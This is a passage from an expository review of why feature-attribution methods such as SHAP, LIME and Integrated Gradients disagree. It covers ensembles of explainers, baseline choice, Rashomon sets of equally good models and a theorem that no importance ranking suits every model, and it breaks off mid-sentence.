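Minimising $Q$ with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1 is a *quadratic programme*, a standard type of problem that software solves reliably without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The terms with $i = k$ are the squared misses of single explainers, and the other terms show whether two explainers tend to miss in the same direction. The best mixture gives more weight to explainers whose misses are small and cancel each other out. The same approach works for sensitivity, or for both measures at once.

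Decker and colleagues prove two results about such mixtures. The first is that a mixture's score equals the weighted average of its members' scores minus a term for their diversity. This has the same form as Rieger and Hansen's decomposition, with the measured outcome of the test in place of the unknown true explanation, so it also compares the mixture with an average member.

The second concerns the search for weights. An analyst can only try a limited number of blurred regions, say $m$, and the best weights for those may not be the best overall. With high probability, the shortfall is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{m}$, so four times as many trials halve the bound. Apart from this shortfall, an optimised mixture, unlike the plain mean, can't score worse than its best explainer on the chosen measure, because putting all the weight on that explainer is allowed.

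Experiments by Decker and colleagues support this. They chose weights using 50 trials per image and scored the result on 200 new trials. On VGG16, weights chosen for stability reduced sensitivity to 0.424, well below Guided Backpropagation's 0.515. On infidelity, at least one single explainer beat the plain mean on all five networks tested, sometimes only slightly. Weights chosen for infidelity beat every single explainer and every other mixture.

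The gains depend on which measure the user chooses to optimize. On VGG16, the weights chosen for infidelity had a sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the plain mean. They also did poorly on a second test of faithfulness, which removes the top-ranked pixels and records the fall in the classifier's confidence. Lower scores are better on this test. On ResNet18, averaged over nine levels of removal, these weights scored −9.50, against −9.57 for the plain mean and −9.77 for Guided Backpropagation. Weights chosen for stability scored best, at −10.37. The infidelity weights kept their lead on infidelity when Decker and colleagues replaced pixels with zeros or the image's mean instead of blurring them, so the improvement carries over to similar versions of the chosen measure.

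The optimiser therefore directly improves only the score it was given. Depending on the measure, a better score may or may not bring the explanation closer to what the model computed. Sensitivity is a weak measure of an explanation's accuracy, because an explainer that returned the same list for every input would get a perfect score of 0.

Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the explainers could carry over into the mixture, and they recommend using a diverse set. Adding explainers helps less as the set grows. On ResNet18, sensitivity fell from 0.52 with two explainers to 0.43 with three, but only to 0.41 with seven. The third explainer was Guided Backpropagation, so much of the first drop may come from adding one very stable explainer.

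### Units, signs and ranks

Numbers must be in a common unit before they can be averaged, and the choice of unit can change the result. Of the two invented explanations of the loan decision in the previous section, explanation A gave income 14 points and debt 7, while explanation B gave income a coefficient of 0.08 and debt 0.30. A direct average puts income first because A's numbers are larger. If the analyst first converts each number into a share of its own list's total size, income averages 30% and debt 33%, so debt comes first. Pratama and Tseng's average of SHAP and LIME scores had the same problem.

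*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) reports the same effect in heatmaps. Without rescaling, the explainer with the largest values dominated the average, and different rescaling methods produced different combined heatmaps.

A second problem arises when explanations disagree about a feature's sign. Both loan explanations ranked the number of credit cards third, but in A it raised the risk and in B it lowered it. Its shares were +17% and −17%, which average to about zero. This puts it below time in current job, which both explainers ranked last. An applicant who read the average would conclude that credit cards played no part in the decision, although both explanations included them as a factor.

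The ImageNet experiments don't show how serious this is, because Rieger and Hansen kept only positive evidence and Decker and colleagues took absolute values. Opposite signs therefore could not cancel. But the sign is often what a loan applicant most needs to know.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, designed an aggregate for tables of data with this problem in mind. They rank the features by absolute size under each of three explainers and combine the ranks:

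$$s_i = \frac{\sum_l w_{l,i}\, r_{l,i}}{\sum_l w_{l,i}}\,\big(1 + 0.15\, n_i\big)$$

Here $r_{l,i}$ is the rank of feature $i$ under explainer $l$, and the weight $w_{l,i}$ is larger when the attribution is close to zero, which pushes unimportant features down the list. The number $n_i$ counts the explainers that disagree about the sign. Features with low scores are the most important. If one explainer disagrees about the sign, a feature with an average rank of 3 gets a score of 3.45. The feature is then treated as somewhat less important but stays on the list, whereas a plain mean might have removed it.

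Vascotto and colleagues compared this method with the plain mean on eight datasets. They checked how often the ranking of features stayed stable under small, realistic changes to the input. The plain mean gave robust explanations for more cases on four datasets, the new method did so on three, and neither produced any on the eighth. Although the penalty solves the problem of cancelling signs, it does not make explanations more stable in general.

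They also state that an aggregate should never be more robust than its most robust member. This doesn't always hold. On MobileNetV2, one of Decker and colleagues' networks, the plain mean was less sensitive (0.586) than the steadiest single explainer (0.747). However, the two groups measure stability differently, one by rankings and the other by distances between attributions.

Penalties for disagreement have brought only small gains on images. Mahlau and Nolde compared ten ways of combining seven explainers. One of their tests adds the top-ranked pixels to a picture of random noise and records how quickly the classifier recognises the object. The best rule subtracted half the standard deviation from the mean and raised the score from 0.381 to 0.390 on ImageNet and from 0.674 to 0.680 on traffic signs. Several of the more elaborate rules did worse than the plain mean. The plain mean beat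 all seven explainers on this test, but three of them beat it on the reverse test, which deletes pixels.

More recently, researchers have tried to balance several measures at once. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that looks for simple conditions under which the prediction stays the same. They score each explainer on simplicity, stability and faithfulness, and give more weight to explainers that come close to the best score on all three. They then give each feature points for its rank under each explainer and add them up.

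Their stated goal is only that the combined explanation should avoid the worst value on any measure. On five datasets, three of them from credit scoring, it usually did well on simplicity, but SHAP alone was always the most stable. On one credit dataset, the combined explanation came last or tied for last on faithfulness, depending on how they set the weights. These comparisons used only ten applicants per credit dataset, so the differences in faithfulness could easily be due to chance.

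Other tools also use combined explanations. In *MESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose a measure of whether a model's explanations are less stable for some groups of people, such as Black women, than for others. They first merge explainers such as SHAP and LIME into a convex combination, which they call a "stabilizing mechanism", citing Bhatt and colleagues. Merging the explainers may hide some of the differences in stability they want to measure. If LIME's explanations were erratic for one group and SHAP's were steady for everyone, the combination would show a smaller gap between groups than LIME alone. A person in that group whose bank uses LIME would still get the erratic explanation.

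## Second position: the methods answer different questions

Averaging makes sense when several explainers estimate the same quantity. According to the second position, they usually estimate different quantities, so two attributions of one prediction can differ without either being wrong. A model consisting of a single multiplication can show this.

### Three correct attributions of one product

The model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ predicts 2 for the input $(2, 1)$. Sarpong and Commey use the same function at $(1, 1)$ to show that explainers can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Because the two input values here are unequal, the explainers' feature rankings differ too.

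The gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (1, 2)$. If $x_2$ rises by 0.01, the prediction rises by 0.02, while the same rise in $x_1$ adds 0.01.

SHAP with the baseline $(0, 0)$ switches the features from zero to their actual values one at a time. Switching the first leaves the prediction at 0, because the other feature is still zero, and switching the other then raises the prediction to 2. Each feature goes last in one of the two orders, so averaging over the orders gives the attribution $(1, 1)$.

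With the baseline $(1, 1)$, SHAP starts from a prediction of 1. The second feature already has its actual value, so its attribution is 0. Moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 in either order, so the full attribution is $(1, 0)$.

| Explainer | Attribution | Scaled to sum to 1 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (0.33, 0.67) | How fast does the prediction change with each feature? |
| SHAP, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | How much of the rise from 0 to 2 is due to each feature? |
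| SHAP, baseline (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | How much of the rise from 1 to 2 is due to each feature? |

All three lists are correct, yet $x_2$ ranks first in one, ties in another and ranks last in the third. The scaled lists average to about $(0.61, 0.39)$, which is neither the ratio of the slopes nor the right split of either rise, so it answers none of the three questions. The unscaled lists average to $(1, 1)$, which matches the zero-baseline answer only by coincidence. At the input $(2, 3)$, the unscaled average is $(2.67, 2.67)$, which matches none of the three lists.

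### The choices that fix the question

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. For the explainers described so far, the choices that matter most are the baseline, the meaning of a feature's absence, the path from the baseline to the input, the size and shape of the neighbourhood, and the treatment of interactions.

The two SHAP lists above differ only in the baseline, but how SHAP fills in unknown features can matter just as much. Suppose the bank's model uses income and ignores debt, but in the bank's records each can be worked out exactly from the other. *Marginal* SHAP fills in unknown features regardless of the known ones. It describes how the model uses debt, so it gives debt zero credit. *Conditional* SHAP takes the known features into account, so it describes what an observer can learn about the prediction from debt. Because an applicant's debt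 reveals the income, debt gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

Researchers have argued for each version. Sarpong and Commey report that critics of the conditional version say it confuses association with causation, while critics of the marginal version say it tests the model on combinations of features that never occur. Sarpong and Commey also cite earlier work that found at least four different quantities called "Shapley value", which disagree even on simple examples.

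The path matters because completeness fixes only the total credit, not how it is divided between the features. If the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ raises $x_1$ first, $x_2$ gets all 2 units of credit, and if it raises $x_2$ first, $x_1$ gets them all. The straight line that Integrated Gradients follows gives each feature 1 unit.

Even with the same baseline, explainers can treat interactions differently. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) discusses the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients returns $(1, 0)$ because $x_1$ is the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so only $x_1$ has a nonzero gradient. SHAP returns $(0.5, 0.5)$ because neither feature can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who first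 raised this case, called the preference between the two answers subjective.

### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, sort explainers into four groups by how they measure an effect:

- The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the prediction is to each feature.
- Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network one layer at a time, measure effects against a reference point built into the method, usually zero.
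- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure effects against a baseline that the user picks.
- Shapley-based explainers, such as DeepSHAP, average over many baselines drawn from the data.

Koenen and Wright trained a network on data generated by $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4$ plus noise, where $X_2$ averages 2. If the network has learned the formula and $X_2$ is exactly 2, an explainer with a zero baseline gives $X_2$ a contribution of 2, and one that uses the average as its baseline gives it 0. The gradient for $X_2$ is 1 in every case because the slope is constant.

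They then ran larger simulations. In one, the outcome was a sum of 12 separate effects, and they trained 200 networks for each setting. They checked how closely each feature's attributions followed its true effect across 1,000 test cases. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley-based explainers followed the true effects closely, but the gradient's correlations for continuous features scattered around zero. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, and the explainers had to identify them. The gradient did this almost perfectly for linear effects and for categorical features, while explainers with a single baseline had clear weaknesses.

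So the gradient failed at dividing up the prediction but was among the best at finding the features that matter. This is good evidence for the second position. If the explainers all measured the same thing, some better than others, the gradient should have done badly on both tasks.

Koenen and Wright go further and conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. Their simulations support this less well, because the features were independent and their effects were additive. In such a model, complete and linear explainers with the same baseline have to agree, so almost nothing but the baseline could make them differ. They acknowledge that they did not study interactions or correlated features. They also compared attributions with the formula that generated the data, so a faithful explanation of a network that had learned a weak effect badly would have scored lower.

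### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put the neighbourhood at the centre of their account. They treat an explanation as a simple model $g$ that imitates $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of simple models, usually linear, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$. The random change to the input, $\xi$, is drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{Z}$, which defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues prove that eight common explainers solve this problem for different choices of $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. The gradient matches the slopes of $f$ and $g$ in a vanishingly small neighbourhood, and SmoothGrad matches them in a wider one. Integrated Gradients matches slopes at scaled-down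 copies of the input. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, match predictions on inputs with some features switched off, but they weight those inputs differently.

The account does not cover Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, two of the five methods in Rieger and Hansen's ensemble, so it gives no neighbourhood in which their heatmaps would be correct.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this framework. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the largest error that the best simple model makes over the input space. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its error is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. This is because every simple model errs by at least that much at some input, and one can draw a neighbourhood that contains that input.

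The product $x_1 x_2$ shows how this happens. The gradient at $(2, 1)$ corresponds to the plane $g = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, which is very accurate near that input but predicts −2 at the origin, where the model returns 0. The SHAP attribution with a zero baseline corresponds to $g = x_1/2 + x_2$, which is exact at the origin and at $(2, 1)$, but its slopes are half the model's true slopes at $(2, 1)$.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists somewhere, perhaps far from any realistic applicant. An experiment by Han and colleagues is more informative because it used ordinary data. They explained 100 predictions of a network that estimates a country's life expectancy, then altered the features that each explanation ranked lowest. An explanation did well if the prediction barely changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient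 times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. This matches the split that Krishna and colleagues found on the COMPAS data.

Han and colleagues propose choosing among explainers by testing them on a model that is itself linear, $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j$. They say that an explainer should return the weights $w_j$. For continuous features, the gradient passes this test, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because they return $w_j x_j$. Koenen and Wright instead say that an ideal explainer returns numbers proportional to $w_j x_j$, so the gradient fails by their standard.

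Both the weight and the product could be useful to the applicant with $80,000 of debt. If a linear model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk per $1,000 of debt, the weight shows how much the applicant would gain by repaying some of it. The product, 16 points, shows how much of the risk comes from the debt as a whole. But two groups of researchers who agree that explainers measure different things have set opposite standards for explaining the simplest possible model. We can use the second position to work out what each explainer measures, but not which measurement is wanted.

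### More than one ground truth

Camburu and colleagues argue that even a fully known model can have more than one correct explanation. They return to the film-review program from Camburu's thesis. The program looks first for "very good", then "nice", then "good". It gives the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good" a score of 0.9.

One correct explanation is a *minimal sufficient subset*, a set of words that produces the same score on its own, but not if any word is removed. Here it is "very" and "good". The Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times the credit of "very" because it would keep the score at 0.7 if "good" were removed, even though it is not in the sufficient subset. The subset describes the full review, while the Shapley values average each word's effect over shortened versions of it.

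Sometimes neither explanation is enough. Another invented program adds up scores for a beer's appearance, smell and taste, and is given a review that mentions an "amazing appearance", a "good smell" and a "bad taste". The smell and taste scores cancel out, so the sufficient subset contains only "amazing" and "appearance". The Shapley values include every aspect, but they are 0.15 for the word "smell" and 0.03 for "taste", although the program treats the two aspects alike.

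Camburu and colleagues suggest giving users both the subset and the Shapley values. For the review that called a film "good" and then "nice", the subset shows that "nice" was enough for the score, and the Shapley values show that "good" was a backup. Averaging the two explanations would lose this information, since it comes from the difference between them.

### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) also uses the differences between methods. It covers explainers that work by removing features, a group that excludes the gradient, and traces their disagreement to interactions and dependence between features. It then divides the data into regions where both effects are weak.

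The paper's toy model is $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ tends to follow $X_3$. Averaging over all the other features gives $X_1$ an effect of zero, because the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel. Keeping the other features at their actual values gives $3x_1x_2$. If the analyst splits the cases by $X_2$, both measures give $3x_1$ where $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $X_2 = -1$. Splitting on $X_3$ likewise removes the difference between the marginal and conditional effects of $X_4$.

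GRANITE finds such splits by growing a decision tree. It tries many ways to split the data into two regions, recalculates both explanations inside each region, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement. It then repeats this within each region. Limits on the tree's depth and the size of the regions keep the number of regions manageable.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals. The two ways of measuring effects disagreed strongly about the hour of the day. GRANITE split the data mainly by working day, which makes sense because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For a model made of many small decision trees, 30% of the original disagreement remained after one split, 12% after two levels of splits and 4% after three. For marginal and conditional effects, the figures were 36%, 16% and 11%.

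The explanations agree partly because GRANITE has changed the question for both explainers, which now compare a case only with others in its region. Suppose debt raises risk almost only for applicants with low incomes. Within the low-income group, both explainers would attribute a high score mostly to debt. Income would still matter a great deal, but its role would be to define the group, and an applicant who saw only the attribution would miss it. Herbinger and colleagues also note that smoothly changing effects may require many regions, which makes the result harder to read.

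### When no version of absence is neutral

Radar images are a harder test of the second position because it is unclear what should count as removing part of an image. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. The researchers replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. They varied the size and shape of the patches and compared five replacements: the lowest value in the image data, the average value of dry background, a random value typical of the surroundings, a patch from another image, and the original pixels in shuffled order.

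Water usually looks dark on radar, so "removing" a patch of dry land by filling it with the lowest value makes it look like water. The resulting maps generally showed the background as more important than the water. Shuffling the pixels kept their brightness but not their arrangement, and those maps highlighted the shoreline.

The choice of replacement could even reverse the result. In scenes with wide rivers, replacing patches with average background made water count as evidence for the prediction and land as evidence against it. Shuffling the pixels reversed both signs. The size of the patches mattered too, since a large patch could cover a narrow river and both its banks, and its single score could not show which had affected the prediction.

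Schlegel and Hänsch then deleted the regions that each map ranked highest. With the maps based on the lowest value, the network's accuracy hardly changed until the deletions reached the water. With the maps based on average background, accuracy in the wide-river scenes collapsed within the first 30% of deletions. This suggests that some replacements reveal more than others about what the network relies on. But the test also replaced deleted water with average background, which probably favoured maps made the same way. Schlegel and Hänsch had first tried replacing regions with random noise, but the network classified the noisy regions as water.

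Each explanation map correctly shows what happens under its own replacement. But someone who relies on flood maps wants to know whether the network recognises water, and none of the five replacements tests that directly.

### Checking whether two methods really disagree

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for an analyst whose explainers disagree:

1. Check that both explain the same output, for instance a probability in both cases, and that both use the same features. A score for a single pixel can't be compared with a score for a region.
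2. Compare the baselines and the meaning of absence.
3. Measure each explainer's approximation error by running it again with many more samples.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if everything matches in the first three steps.

Krishna and colleagues' comparison on photographs would fail at the first step. The two SHAP attributions of $x_1 x_2$ would fail at the second.

The third step is necessary because even identical settings can give different results. Programs usually can't compute exact SHAP values for more than about 20 features, so they estimate them from a sample. Suppose two analysts explain $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, and each samples ten random orders of the features. Every order gives both units of credit to whichever feature comes last. The exact values are tied, but ten orders split evenly only about 25% of the time, so each analyst has about a 75%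 chance of reporting that one feature matters more, and they may well name different ones. In this situation the first position is right, and averaging more runs brings both analysts closer to $(1, 1)$. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, from about 0.32 with ten orders to 0.03 with a thousand.

Sarpong and Commey also state a stronger principle, that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. This principle is too strong. Integrated Gradients and SHAP disagree about $\min(x_1, x_2)$ because they follow different routes from the same baseline, but they would agree about any model that adds up separate effects. Their disagreement therefore shows that the features interact, which is a fact about the model. GRANITE depends on this kind of evidence when it searches for splits.

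### Whether users know what they are asking

A larger difficulty for the second position is that people rarely ask a question precise enough to determine which explainer to use. A loan applicant who asks "why was I refused?" has not specified a baseline or a path. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies, which includes the baseline, the meaning of absence and the number of samples. Camburu and colleagues would leave the choice of explainer to informed users, but the participants in Krishna and colleagues' online study often chose by reputation or intuition.

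The person who chooses the question may have an interest in the answer. Koenen and Wright warn that someone can pick a baseline to make a particular feature look more or less relevant. A bank that does not want to discuss income could compare the applicant with people who have the same income. Income would get no credit, and the bank could truthfully say that the attribution was correct.

A correct answer may also tell the user very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an explanation should at least reveal something about the model that the prediction alone does not. It argues that common explanations fail to do this unless one can assume that the model is fairly simple or changes little between similar inputs. Such assumptions matter because different models can produce the same prediction and attribution. At $(2, 1)$, both $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1/2 +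 x_2$ predict 2 and, with a zero baseline, have SHAP values $(1, 1)$. Someone who knows only the prediction and the attribution can't tell which model produced them, or whether doubling $x_2$ would raise the prediction to 4, as in the product, or to 3, as in the sum. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind for complete and linear explainers.

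## Third position: the disagreement belongs to a set of equally good models

Two different models can share both a prediction and an attribution. Models that predict equally well can also have different attributions, even when the analyst uses the same explainer with the same settings. According to the third position, explaining only one of these models makes an arbitrary choice of model look like a finding, so the analyst should also examine the others.

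The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same death. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, quote Breiman's warning that the problem "needs serious attention". They take their definition of the Rashomon set from a 2019 paper by Fisher and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H}, \epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \epsilon\}$$

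Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models considered, $\hat{L}(h)$ is a model's average error on the data, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error the analyst will accept. The analyst chooses all three, and whether a model is in the set can depend on these choices.

Models with similar average error can make different predictions for the same case. Laberge and colleagues studied house-price models whose error was at most $200 above that of the best model. For the cheapest house in the data, which sold for $52,000, the models' predictions ranged from $40,000 to $83,000.

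### Two copies of one feature

Suppose the bank records income twice, once from the application form ($x_1$) and once from payroll records ($x_2$), and the two always match in its data. On a scale where the baseline applicant has an income of 0 and the current applicant has 1, consider three models:

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Attribution at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
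| A: $x_1$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B: $x_2$ | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a zero baseline all give these attributions. The average of A's and B's attributions is (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong for both models, since A ignores the payroll record and B ignores the form. But it is exactly right for C, which averages their predictions.

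SHAP uses only a model's outputs, so with the same baseline, two models can have different SHAP values only if their outputs differ for some input. As the last column shows, the outputs of A and B differ when the two records differ. This never happens in the bank's data, so no accuracy test on that data can tell the models apart. A typing error in the payroll records would make the two records differ, and the models would then give different outputs.

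Conditional SHAP would again split the credit evenly, giving (0.5, 0.5) for all three models. The explanations would then agree, but only because they would no longer depend on which record each model uses.

### What the average explains

The average of A's and B's attributions is right for C because these explainers are *additive across models*: the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions, and halving a model halves its attribution. (This differs from the property called "linear" earlier, which concerns a single model.) For $M$ models it follows that

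$$\phi\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} f_k,\; x\Big) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \phi(f_k, x)$$

Laberge and colleagues credit this result to a 2021 paper by Shaikhina and colleagues. The result generally does not apply to LIME, because LIME may keep different features for different models.

So the average over a model ensemble has a clear meaning, unlike the average of a gradient and a SHAP value. If the bank makes its decisions with the averaged model, it should report the averaged attribution. If it uses model A alone, the first position's error decomposition does not help, because B's attribution is not an estimate of A's.

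The baseline and the output scale must also match. Many classifiers add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, then convert the total to a probability. If one model outputs a risk of 50% and another 90%, the average probability is 70%, but the average of the log-odds corresponds to 75%. Averaged log-odds attributions explain the model that returns 75%, so they don't explain the model a bank uses if it averages the probabilities.

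The result fails for *mean absolute SHAP*, a common measure of a feature's overall importance that averages the sizes of its SHAP values over many inputs, ignoring their signs. Suppose the two income records are either both 1 or both −1, equally often, with a baseline of zero. The models $2x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_2 - x_1$ then make the same predictions as A and B. Their mean absolute SHAP values are (2, 1) and (1, 2), which average to (1.5, 1.5). But the average of the two models is C, whose values are (0.5, 0.5). Opposite signs cancel when the models are averaged but not when the mean absolute SHAP values are, so averaging those values can overstate a feature's importance in the averaged model, here by a factor of three.

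### How much good models differ in practice

Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the explanations of five models on each of 24 datasets. Three were gradient boosting models, built with the programs XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. *Gradient boosting* builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The other two models were a random forest and a logistic regression. The study used only test cases that all five models labeled the same way, about 68% of the total, and compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, for 93,510 comparisons in all.

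The mean rank correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In a related analysis of 20 datasets, 77% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. On census data, XGBoost and logistic regression gave 200 people the same income labels. The main features were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag only the logistic regression. If the attributions are faithful, that result is correct because the two models are different.

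Thackshanaramana B argues that the class of model causes the gap. A feature's SHAP value can depend on the other features' values in a tree but not in a linear model, so more data will not remove the difference if the outcome involves interactions. This mechanism is plausible, but the size of the gap is harder to interpret. The models had to agree only on the label, so a risk of 51% and one of 95% could count as the same prediction. The logistic regression was also less accurate, at 79% on average against 82% to 83% for the others.

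The study also used different SHAP algorithms for the two kinds of model, an exact one for the trees and a sampling approximation for the logistic regression, and these can fill in unknown features differently. With LIME, which treats every model the same way, the gap on five datasets was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP in the main study. Thackshanaramana B attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations making all models look more alike. The use of two SHAP algorithms could also explain some of the difference between the SHAP and LIME results.

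Thackshanaramana B treats another experiment as the central result. When trained on identical data, XGBoost models with different random seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.37. But *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that the seed has no effect unless the user sets XGBoost to train on random subsets of the data. This option is off by default, so the correlation of 1 probably comes from comparing identical models.

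Neural networks fit the account less well. Their explanations had a mean correlation of 0.55 with each other and 0.51 with those of tree-based or linear models, so belonging to the same class made little difference. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges this as a limitation and suspects that the random starting point of training causes it.

The study also proposes a score for single cases, the mean rank correlation between the explanations of several models that give the same label. When four models scored above 0.7, a fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when they scored below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as these results, so they may not apply to other data. The score predicts whether another model would have a similar explanation, which is useful to a bank that is still choosing a model.

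### Why no ranking suits every model

*The Attribution Impossibility* turns this kind of disagreement into a theorem. The theorem is about a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its mean absolute SHAP value, and it considers three requirements for a ranking:

- *Faithful*: if a model gives feature $j$ more importance than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model in the set.
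- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair of features, without ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction, the meaning of "complete" elsewhere in this field.

To prove this, suppose one good model gives $j$ more importance than $k$, and another gives $k$ more importance than $j$. A complete ranking has to rank one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model has to rank $k$ above $j$, so no ranking can meet all three requirements. In the income example, any ranking that puts the application form first is wrong about B.

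"Faithful" here means only that the ranking matches the importance scores. Whether those scores reflect what the model computed is a separate question.

Showing that such opposed models exist is harder, and the paper's main argument uses symmetry. Suppose that swapping two features, $j$ and $k$, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then swapping these inputs in any model that relies more on $j$ gives a model that has the same expected error but relies more on $k$. In the same way, B is A with its inputs swapped.

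Correlated features are rarely interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. On a breast cancer dataset, tumour perimeter and area had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order had a flip rate of 48% across 50 XGBoost models, which is close to chance. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and their flip rate was 2%.

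### What the computer-checked proofs assume

The researchers checked 305 theorems and lemmas in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist. A version specific to gradient boosting needs four axioms about which features the trees use and how often. A formula for how unequally a boosted model uses two correlated features needs nine axioms. Only the results about averaging and about how many models a stability test requires use all 16.

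Lean guarantees that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that real software satisfies the axioms. The formula for unequal use, for example, predicts a larger imbalance than was measured. The axioms describe a process in which the first tree splits on one of two correlated features and uses up the signal they share, leaving later trees only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the other feature's signal, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The first feature should therefore get $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much importance as the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio of splits was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. The paper calls such predictions order-of-magnitude, and the core theorem does not depend on them.

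### How common unstable rankings are

*The Attribution Impossibility* also surveys 77 public datasets. The researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each, with random sampling switched on, and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, three or more of the 20 models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the 43 with 20 or more.

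The 68% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't mean 68% of rankings are unreliable. A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The paper considers 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models often miss an unstable pair. It gives the chance of detecting one as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. Its table suggests that the first figure applies when 10% of all models would give the minority ranking, and the second when 15% would. But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If only 5% of all models would give the minority ranking, three or more of 20 will give it 7.5% of the time, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has many chances for this to happen. The true share could therefore be lower or higher than 68%.

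On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable for neural networks, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Some of the networks' instability could have been noise in the explainer, since SHAP values for networks are approximations. To check, the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times, using different random samples as the baseline. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

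### DASH and the number of models

The paper's remedy is DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP). The analyst trains $M$ models with different random seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across models. If the difference between two features is not statistically significant, DASH reports a tie, giving up completeness for stability.

The number of models needed depends on how close two features are. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in their average importance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. Averaging $M$ independent models reduces the standard deviation to $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the chance of getting the order wrong is $\Phi(-\Delta\sqrt{M}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Keeping this chance below $\delta$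 requires

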